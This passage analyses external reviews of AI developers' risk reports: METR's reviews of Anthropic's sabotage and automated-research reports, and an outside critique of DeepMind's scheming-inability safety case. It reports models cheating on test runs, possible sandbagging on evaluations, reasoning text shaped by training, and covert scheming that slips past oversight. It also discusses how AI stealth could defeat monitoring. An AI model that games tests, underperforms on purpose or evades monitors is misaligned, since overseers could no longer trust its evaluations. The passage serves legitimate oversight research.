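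The recommendations, however, call for more disclosure, more outside testing and more protection for employees who speak out, all of which the largest developers might have preferred to avoid. A skeptic would not expect such recommendations from authors with a stake in the industry. Small AI companies might gain from rules that fall mostly on large ones, but the authors warned against exempting developers just because they are small.

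The international report is open to the opposite suspicion, that people who already feared AI wrote it. Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI, with money from the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and others. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, prioritizes catastrophic risk from AI and has also funded Epoch AI, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, each of which had an employee among the writers. Prominent scientists who think such fears are exaggerated, such as Yann LeCun, are not listed as contributors. The 2024 rules promised transparency about contributors' interests, but the 2026 list includes only their affiliations.

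The 2026 edition also covers less than the first, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after wide consultation and to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. Those reasons are sound, but the change also means the report now focuses on the dangers that most worry its safety-minded funders.

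Still, the text reads like the work of more than one camp. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and the two have argued together that AI is an ordinary technology whose effects will arrive slowly. The report states that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, and that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment. A group that wanted to frighten governments would probably have stated both points less plainly.

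The two reports also share experts, which is a less obvious problem. The California report "build[s] directly upon" the international report of January 2025 for its account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Four of the California authors (Bommasani, Liang, Dawn Song and Inioluwa Deborah Raji) had contributed to the international report, and its chair, Bengio, then reviewed the California draft. Bommasani and Singer later wrote for the 2026 international edition, and Cuéllar reviewed it informally. The California authors disclosed in a footnote that some of them had also written a federal committee's advice on incident reporting, but they added no such note about the international report. They also relied heavily on an index of AI companies' openness that Bommasani had helped create.

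Some overlap is hard to avoid, because few people know this subject well enough to write about it. The California report openly uses the international report as a summary, not as independent confirmation of its own findings. But a legislator who found the same claim in both could easily think that two separate groups of experts had reached it.

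## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

The two government reports could cite AI developers' safety findings but could not check them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let one outside body, the nonprofit METR, look more closely. Between August 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three of Anthropic's documents on the risks of its own models. METR read material that Anthropic would not publish, questioned Anthropic's staff, and then published its verdicts.

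METR's reviews were commissioned, and METR had no power to prevent Anthropic from publishing a report or releasing a model. In 2026, Anthropic could block publication of a review. METR's questions still led Anthropic to correct several claims, including one about how it had trained its models.

### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to making a full written case about the dangers of a model's own behavior once its models pass a certain level of ability. They had not passed it in 2025, but the company wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) for practice. According to the report, Anthropic had never prepared such a case before and knew of no other developer that had. Anthropic called the document a risk report because it estimates the existing risk, whereas a safety case argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

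The report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research, corrupting its successors' training data, or skewing the decisions of a government that used it. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable at long tasks to do much of this, could not reliably hide its actions on complex ones, and probably had no lasting dangerous goals. It judged the risk to be very low but not negligible.

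According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent a draft to a small team at METR on 20 August 2025, and they discussed it in a shared chat channel until late October. METR read the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's earlier tests of Opus 4's behavior, and the internal evidence behind the company's decision that the model had not reached a more dangerous level of autonomy. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another testing organization, about an early version of the model.

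### The assurance checklist

A reviewer who has the test results still has to make assumptions about the model behind them. If a developer had trained a model in a way that quietly lowered its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, for instance, the low scores would be misleading. METR wrote down ten assumptions of this kind and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. METR calls this an assurance checklist, and had used a similar one with OpenAI for its evaluation of GPT-5. The assumptions included these:

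- The model had no surprising abilities or unusual features that Anthropic had kept from METR.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests at any point in its training.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look more honest or harmless than it was.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.

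METR published the questions but not the answers. It asked Anthropic to make the answers available to its own employees. This was an easy safeguard, since anyone who knew an answer was false would have had a chance to object. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to see whether they would give the same ones. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff in private. By the time of publication METR had managed to interview only one person, which is a weak test, though that person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's.

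The checklist did catch one important error. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this text for signs of bad intentions. The text is weaker evidence if training has discouraged the model from writing such things down. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic blamed internal miscommunication, which it said it had discovered only because of METR's questions.

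This looks like an honest mistake, and it shows that a developer can be wrong about its own training. A referee who saw only the manuscript would have had no reason to doubt the original claim.

METR had to take some other answers on trust. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier Claude model, based partly on an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into training it. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic explained how it made the estimate, but METR could not verify the figure. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of staff breaking its safety policy on sabotage risks.

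### Four tests for redactions

A redaction removes specific information from a published text at the request of its owner. Anthropic gave METR the report both with and without its redactions and asked for public comment on them. METR applied four tests:

1. **Scope:** what kind of information is missing, and how much of it?
2. **Justification:** are the publicly stated reasons for removing it sound?
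3. **Balance:** do the company's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in seeing it?
4. **Materiality:** does the missing information bear on any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

The redactions were small and covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filters its training data. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets, and METR agreed that these reasons applied. METR also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, so readers could be fairly sure that nothing else had been removed.

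For an outsider, the most useful test of a redaction is whether it is material to the reviewer's assessment. METR found only two redacted points that mattered to its assessment: the compute estimate and the differences between Opus 4 and the slightly newer Opus 4.1. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the details private but asked for a summary of them, and Anthropic changed the public version in response. Readers therefore know which parts of the argument depend on redacted evidence and that METR has seen that evidence.

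### From 23 issues to 12

METR sorted its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on one of the claims, but the conclusion still holds. A critical issue would probably affect the conclusion.

According to METR, an earlier draft of the pilot review contained 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version has nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. Because some of those 12 were new, more than 11 of the original 23 must have been removed. METR did not publish the earlier list, so readers cannot tell from the counts how Anthropic dealt with them. It may have supplied better evidence or softened a claim.

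One of METR's remaining objections was that Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal bad behavior, because a model might recognize a test and behave well during it. Another was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research. But METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had very limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

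*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* says that the company largely agreed with the reviews but did not share every concern. More time might have settled some of the disagreements, but Anthropic preferred to publish the report and the reviews as they stood. The company also credited the exercise with changes to how it trains models, meant to keep the models' written reasoning honest and easier to check.

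As in 2026, a nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to read METR's review before publication. Anthropic made no changes. METR described an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and not judge the conclusions.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, late on 10 February 2026. News coverage began at once, and Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported the company's warnings and its view that the risk was low but not negligible. METR began its official review the next day and published it on 12 March, so the public had Anthropic's conclusion for a month before it had METR's opinion of it.

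METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades each major claim in three ways. For the reasoning and for the information provided, the grade is "sufficient", "significant issue(s)" or "critical issue(s)". METR then states separately how far it agrees with the claim. It published two versions of the review, one of the February report and one of a revision that it received on 3 March. The grades for the main claims were as follows:

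| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning, February | Reasoning, March | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained in Anthropic's usual way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly in February, fully in March |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Significant issues | Uncertain |
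| Limits on the model's abilities, with current safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Significant issues | Yes |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Significant issues | Yes |

METR graded the information as sufficient for all five claims in both versions. It judges separately whether Anthropic has argued well for a claim and whether the claim is true, so it could accept the claim in the last row for reasons of its own despite faulting Anthropic's argument. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

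In its own measurements, METR had found 19 test runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It warned that the equipment and the checks for cheating had differed between the two models. Cheating on a programming task is far less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but Anthropic's tests had missed some behavior of this kind, and METR suspected that they might have missed other things too.

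### More than two dozen questions

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report, and some led to several rounds of messages. The private answers persuaded METR to drop three of its objections entirely. METR still listed them in its February version, labeled "Issue resolved by private correspondence", so readers can see that the published argument had a gap and that Anthropic filled it privately.

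METR downgraded a fourth objection from significant to minor. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR wanted to know more about the results. Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had since reviewed those tasks and found nothing more worrying than usual.

In another answer, Anthropic admitted that an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

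The report had five redactions. Anthropic labeled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted this label for most of the text, though one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic labeled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, but none of the five redactions much affected its conclusions.

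METR applied these tests only to passages that Anthropic had written and then removed. It did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other facts it had shared privately, such as the 4% failure rate. A company could therefore pass all four redaction tests by leaving an awkward fact out of the report from the start. METR made some of the privately shared facts public by including them in its review.

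### Two versions of one review

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic revised the report. In the second version of the review, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues concerned where dangerous goals might come from. Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, and METR pointed out that earlier stages of training could also produce such goals. In the other, METR asked for clearer, testable statements about the abilities a model would need for sabotage.

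In its announcement, METR (2026) recommended the February version to readers because it assesses the report as METR first received it. This was a good decision, because publishing only the second version would have made Anthropic's original argument look stronger than it was and kept outsiders from seeing what the review had achieved. The second version also includes the full text of the objections that METR dropped, whereas the pilot review gave only the totals before and after.

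### The publication veto

The most important disclosure about METR's independence is in an appendix. Anthropic again read the review before publication under the nondisclosure agreement. It could ask METR to remove sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if it did. METR made one such change, rewording its description of a minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR says none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

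But Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review. METR said that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. In the meantime, METR had the right to tell the public at any stage that it was reviewing the report.

That right makes a veto harder to hide, because if METR announced a review and nothing appeared, people would eventually ask why. But they could not easily tell a veto from a delay or a staff shortage, and the protection works only if METR makes the announcement and somebody remembers it.

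A veto can also affect a review without being used, because a reviewer who hopes to publish, and to receive the next report, has a reason to be polite. There is no sign that METR held back much. In the February version of its review, METR listed eight significant issues and declined to endorse one of Anthropic's four main claims, and Anthropic allowed it to be published. But readers see only the published reviews, so they cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher one.

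### The survey of 16 employees

METR's third review, published in May 2026, covers one section, on automated research, of a broader risk report that Anthropic issued in February. A model that could do the work of scientists without their help might speed up the development of AI, or of weapons, to a dangerous degree. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe in this way.

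Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work to show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

At first, three people had said that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier standard or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR wrote in March that all five had changed their answers. When it looked at the survey again for the May review, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, explaining that this person "was clearly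 answering something different." METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version of the same review, reports more accurately that 15 people answered no after the follow-up and one did not answer directly. Even "no" was a weak answer, because the lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered both someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at zero.

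### What zero out of 16 can show

Suppose that Anthropic had picked the 16 at random from a much larger staff, and that a share *p* of that staff would answer yes. The chance that none of *n* people says yes is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If nobody in the sample of 16 said yes, as many as about 17% of the staff, or one in six, might still have done so. If METR leaves out the missing answer, the sample falls to 15 and this upper bound rises only to about 18%. If the missing answer was really a yes, the bound for one yes among 16 is about 26%. On the original answers, five of the 16 said yes, so the share in the sample alone was 31%.

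A larger survey would lower the bound, to 1% if about 300 people answered and none said yes. But the bound would still apply only to the share of employees who hold an opinion, not to the chance that the opinion is wrong. If all 300 believed the model had a 40% chance of replacing a researcher within three months, the survey would still record 300 noes. The employees might also share blind spots, since they work at the same company and use the same model.

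METR had other reasons to doubt the answers. Its own trials of AI tools had made it skeptical that people can judge how much these tools affect their work. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one heading was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also thought that contacting only the people with worrying answers might bias the result, though it found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option for a chance below 1% or a space to write in any percentage.

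### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. Besides criticizing the weak survey, it objected that a model could be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress might still speed up enormously.

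METR was convinced mostly by evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research alone, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic also gave METR some supporting private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR did not think this was enough on its own.

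This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but most of it came too late to support Anthropic's decision to release the model. A developer has to judge a new model before anybody has used it, so it cannot rely on months of harmless use. METR's verdict did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time of the review.

The outside evidence also affected the grades. METR found no critical issues in May, but noted that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not satisfied it. Its grades therefore depend partly on what it already believes about the conclusion. The objections themselves are a better guide to how well Anthropic argued its case than the absence of the word "critical".

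### What the reviews changed

All three reviews led to revisions or promises of revisions. The counts for the two 2026 reviews come from their itemized lists, and the final figures for May account for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

| Review | Significant issues, first and final | Minor issues, first and final |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
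| Automated research, May 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

The documents differ in length and METR can split one complaint into two, so the rows do not measure whether Anthropic's reports were getting better or worse. Within each row, Anthropic dealt with minor issues more readily than significant ones in 2026. This is to be expected, because adding the word "modest" to the description of a survey, as METR asked in May, takes a few seconds, while gathering better evidence about what a model can do may take months.

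METR's overall verdict agreed with Anthropic's in all three cases. Anthropic was probably right about these models each time, but nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR flatly disagreed, which would be the real test of the arrangement.

METR said that in the pilot it had to assume good faith behind many of Anthropic's answers, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. The checklist works well against honest mistakes, like the one about training pressure, but a dishonest company could give false answers, choose which documents to share, and hope that no employee spoke up. The interviews were METR's defense against this, but it completed only one of them.

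METR also pointed out that it was checking a developer's case, and that outsiders should make their own assessments, with different ideas of what might go wrong. A reviewer who starts from the company's argument tends to consider the same dangers the company did. METR raised some that Anthropic had left out, such as rapid progress without full automation, but it could do little more than ask for a better argument. Later in 2026, METR made its own assessment of research speed at Anthropic.

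The conclusions can also go out of date quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Newer models may be more dangerous, so the change does not show that METR was wrong about Opus 4.6, but anyone who quotes METR's agreement with "very low" should name the model.

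### Internal reviewers and SecureBio

Anthropic also had its own staff review the reports. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes finding flaws in the company's safety arguments, wrote a separate review of the pilot report, which Anthropic published beside METR's. Employees know the company better than outside reviewers do and can easily ask colleagues questions, but they work for the organization whose argument they are judging. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, both teams accepted the risk estimate but had doubts about some of the evidence.

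However, the two reviews were not fully independent. METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, and it saw internal reviews again in 2026. This probably helped METR find weak points faster, but it also makes the agreement between the two teams weaker confirmation than if each had finished before reading the other's work.

METR did not review the chemical and biological parts of the February report, writing that it lacked the relevant expertise. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological dangers, has reviewed an Anthropic risk report in a similar way. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a later critique by another group, cites SecureBio's review as a model for the minimum an outside assessor could do. The assessor would see all the nonpublic data behind the company's judgment, get answers to follow-up questions,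 and publish its conclusions.

The critique relied only on the public evidence about Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's newer models. It agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, but noted that this judgment depended on very few people, possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. METR made much the same complaint about the survey, and it took no special access to make. The critique also suggested that one test had given the model too little computing time to show its full ability, but confirming this required more information, which a reviewer with METR's access could have requested.

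SecureBio has published rules for its assessments of models, which seem to rule out a veto like Anthropic's. It controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports. Developers see the reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but have no authority to remove unfavorable findings. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions, which is close to METR's fourth test for redactions.

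## An uninvited review of Google DeepMind's safety case

METR saw Anthropic's private evidence only because Anthropic allowed it, but anyone can review a safety argument once a developer publishes it. In April 2026 a group of outsiders, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, reviewed one from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind had not asked for the review and had no agreement that allowed it to stop the reviewers.

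### DeepMind's argument

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues published DeepMind's safety case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They reasoned that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. The first was stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The second was basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings that it could use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's tests of both, though by this reasoning lacking either ability would have been enough to make it safe.

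Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call this kind of case an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system is unable to cause harm. A control argument is that the system could cause harm but safeguards prevent it. The reviewers noticed that DeepMind's case is described as an inability argument but relies partly on control, since a model needs exceptional stealth only if somebody is watching it closely.

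### The reviewers

Five of the seven authors were affiliated only with Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, a 12-week program that, according to Ulster University, develops participants' skills through research in small teams. The other two were Robin Bloomfield, who was also at City St George's, University of London, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that rates developers' safety policies. The paper describes a team of six who worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. For some of them, it was their first safety case.

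The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong, the first author of the safety case, clarified its main claim before they began. They saw no internal data and, unlike METR, could not ask the company follow-up questions.

Bloomfield, one of the review's authors, had helped devise the method it uses. Another, Papadatos, had co-written *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which had already faulted DeepMind's safety policy for not explaining what would show that a model could or could not reason in ways that nobody could monitor. Readers can expect the reviewers to favor the method and to be alert to vague thresholds, but neither tie is a reason to dismiss the review.

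### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The method is Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) developed from older practice in safety engineering. In this method, a safety case is a tree with the main claim, a statement that is either true or false, at the top. Below it are smaller claims that together should guarantee it, and the evidence is at the bottom. Each link needs an argument explaining why the lower part supports the upper one.

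Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence is too weak or irrelevant to the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The author has to answer each defeater, or change the system or the argument until the defeater no longer applies. Some doubt always remains, and the author should record it and explain why it is acceptable.

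Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. If *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence, one measure they recommend is:

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

Suppose the claim is that a model lacks some ability, and the evidence is that it failed a test. In this invented example, a model without the ability would fail 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, the measure is 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. But if the test is so badly designed that a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, the measure falls to 0.23. The reviewers thought real figures would be too subjective, so they graded the evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

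The more steps an argument has, the more confident one must be in each step to trust the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues worked through a fragment of a different safety case. The fragment had only seven parts, but they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part to be 95% confident in the whole, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

### The premise about stealth

DeepMind's premise that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm is based on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and that companies will watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch people.

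| Part of the method | Applied to the claim about employees |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" |
| Evidence DeepMind cites | "Threat modelling and examples" |
| Undercutting defeater | The paper contains no formal threat modelling and no worked examples |
| Rebutting defeater | Severe harm has happened at companies with ordinary oversight |
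| Possible repair | Supply the missing evidence, or narrow the claim to a particular workplace with particular controls |

The reviewers' undercutting defeater, an objection that the evidence does not adequately support the claim, is hard to dispute. The only support they found was a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company.

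The reviewers based their rebutting defeater on two corporate disasters, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million when its software sent many unintended orders.

But both were accidents, and DeepMind was worried about deliberate harm. One accident is enough to refute the premise as worded in DeepMind's diagram, quoted in the table, because that version isn't limited to deliberate acts. An accident doesn't refute the version in the text, which is about sabotage, because nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to get past the checks.

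Accidents are still some evidence about sabotage. If a harmful change got through by mistake, a saboteur might have got it through on purpose. But companies make an enormous number of changes, and we hear about the one that went wrong. If a company's checks stop 999 out of 1,000 harmful changes, honest mistakes will probably still cause a disaster over the years, but a saboteur who tries once will almost certainly fail. So the accidents show that oversight has gaps, but not that an insider could reliably find one.

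The relevance of the examples also depends on what counts as severe harm. DeepMind set no threshold, so the reviewers set their own at more than $1 billion in economic damage, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Only the CrowdStrike incident meets it, not the Knight Capital one. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and it could reasonably say that neither incident qualifies.

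Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is a better example. In 2008 the French bank lost €4.9 billion after a trader made huge unauthorized bets and hid them from his managers. He wanted to make money, not to damage the bank, but he deliberately deceived his overseers. To dismiss this example, DeepMind would have to argue that he was among the most skilled deceivers or that the loss was not severe enough.

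The strongest objections to the premise, which don't depend on historical cases, are that AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to check, and that companies have a financial incentive to check less. DeepMind had listed these problems itself. In one of its own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without being detected. I don't think the premise has been refuted, but DeepMind has not established it either, and the rest of the stealth argument depends on it.

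### What the review found

DeepMind left other terms unclear besides "severe harm." The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered the model alone, the model with its software tools, or the whole system, including the people in charge of it. Their sketch of the whole system had 11 components, and DeepMind's tests examined only one, the language model. "Internal deployment" was just as unclear, because it could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

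The main claim was also broader than the argument for it. The argument in the text is about severe harm "via scheming", while the claim in the diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", that is, even if it had aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers took the broad wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. If so, accidents like CrowdStrike's are fair objections to the main claim, even though they provide little evidence about sabotage.

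The reviewers also disputed whether lacking one ability was enough to rule out severe harm. They thought a model with only stealth, or only situational awareness, might still cause such harm in some workplaces, so DeepMind should have to show that both were missing. Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that the tests missed each ability, and that the two errors are independent. The chance that the model has the abilities needed to cause severe harm is then 1% if both are required, but 19% if either is enough.

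The evidence for the two abilities was mixed:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on them | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The reviewers counted 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one task, so the 11 amounted to about three separate tests. Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. DeepMind cited "expert consensus" that severe harm requires situational awareness, but it supported this with two sources, one of which also discusses failures that don't require it. DeepMind also had not ruled out that the model deliberately did badly on the tests.

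One of the reviewers' demands seems excessive for any current AI model. They wrote that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing alone cannot establish. By the formula used above for Anthropic's staff survey, showing this would indeed take about three billion tests without a failure. But no developer could meet this standard, so reviewers cannot use it to tell a good safety case from a bad one.

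### The role of the safety case in the release

The reviewers did not know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as research. They listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to preventing regulation.

Google launched the model in late March 2025 without a safety report, Fortune (2025) reported that April. A six-page model card followed three weeks later. British lawmakers called it "minimal" and accused the company of a breach of trust, according to a later Fortune article (2025). The safety case came out in May, after the model was already public, though DeepMind may have run the tests earlier.

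DeepMind used the work in its official safety documents. A later model card cited the safety case, and the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) treated the tests as evidence that the risk of severe harm was low. But the safety case covers use inside the company, not public release. Version 2.0 of the company's safety framework, which was in force at the time, described only an "initial approach" to deceptive models. The reviewers also relied on version 3.0, which calls the approach exploratory, but Google DeepMind dates that version to September 2025, months after the release.

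Given this uncertainty, the reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, which accounts for much of their harshness. A document that justifies releasing a model arguably needs a hazard log and a numerical risk target, which a research paper introducing new tests does not. The reviewers' choice was defensible because DeepMind had cited the paper as evidence of safety, but DeepMind could fairly reply that the reviewers had judged a research paper as if it were a finished safety case.

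### Credit and reply

The reviewers thanked DeepMind for publishing the case and called it an "excellent example" for their experiment. They wrote that its gaps reflected the state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind. DeepMind had already raised about half of the defeaters, or doubts about the case, on their list. They complained that DeepMind had declared the case sound without explaining why the remaining doubts were acceptable. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording such doubts, proposes that authors record their reasons for dismissing a defeater so that a reviewer can check them.

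Another outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), had praised the tests for their detail and because DeepMind had released them for others to use, although they measured only what a model could do, not what it was inclined to do. According to *Gemini 2.5*, an external group ran its own tests on a preview version and found the model not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm by scheming. DeepMind's conclusion about this model may therefore be right even if its argument was incomplete.

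DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. Its report on a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, predates the review and still describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. In that report, DeepMind defines its danger thresholds as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. The review's main question, how anyone knows what that minimum is, applies to those thresholds too.

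The review itself may have had some outside checking. ICML, a large machine learning conference, lists *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* in its 2026 program, but the listing does not give the track or describe how the paper was refereed.

### What a reviewer can learn from public text

The reviewers needed only close reading to find that the diagram and the text made different claims, that key terms were undefined, and that a citation did not support the sentence attached to it. These faults are in the document itself, so DeepMind's private data could not resolve them, and any reader can confirm them without trusting the reviewers. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, and those notes already contained many of the points the review later developed. A few days' reading by several people might have produced a good part of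 the value of the four person-months.

The reviewers had only DeepMind's public text, so when they reported that it provided no threat modelling, they could not know whether DeepMind had none or had kept it confidential. They also could not check whether DeepMind had reported every test run, whether its oversight worked in practice, or whether something in the model's training had made the results misleading. METR's questions led to the discovery of such a training error at Anthropic. DeepMind released its tests, so outsiders could rerun them on a public model, but they would not learn what had happened in unpublished runs.

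The reviewers' aim also affects what they find. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails. This is a good way to counter a developer's bias toward its own product, but it gives reviewers little reason to look for a charitable reading, and without the developer involved, nobody else will offer one. An uninvited review is therefore better at showing that a developer has not made its argument than at showing that its model is dangerous.

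### What developers should supply

Barrett and colleagues ended with recommendations for developers, most of which would have saved them from guessing. They asked for:

- the decision that the case supports, and the exact version of the model it covers
- a description of the whole system, where it will run, and who can intervene
- a definition of severe harm and an analysis of the ways it could come about, including ways that involve no scheming
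- the full design of each test, the reasons for its pass mark, and any steps taken against deliberate underperformance
- the weakest parts of the argument, the remaining doubts, and why the developer accepts them
- the period for which the case holds, and the changes that would invalidate it

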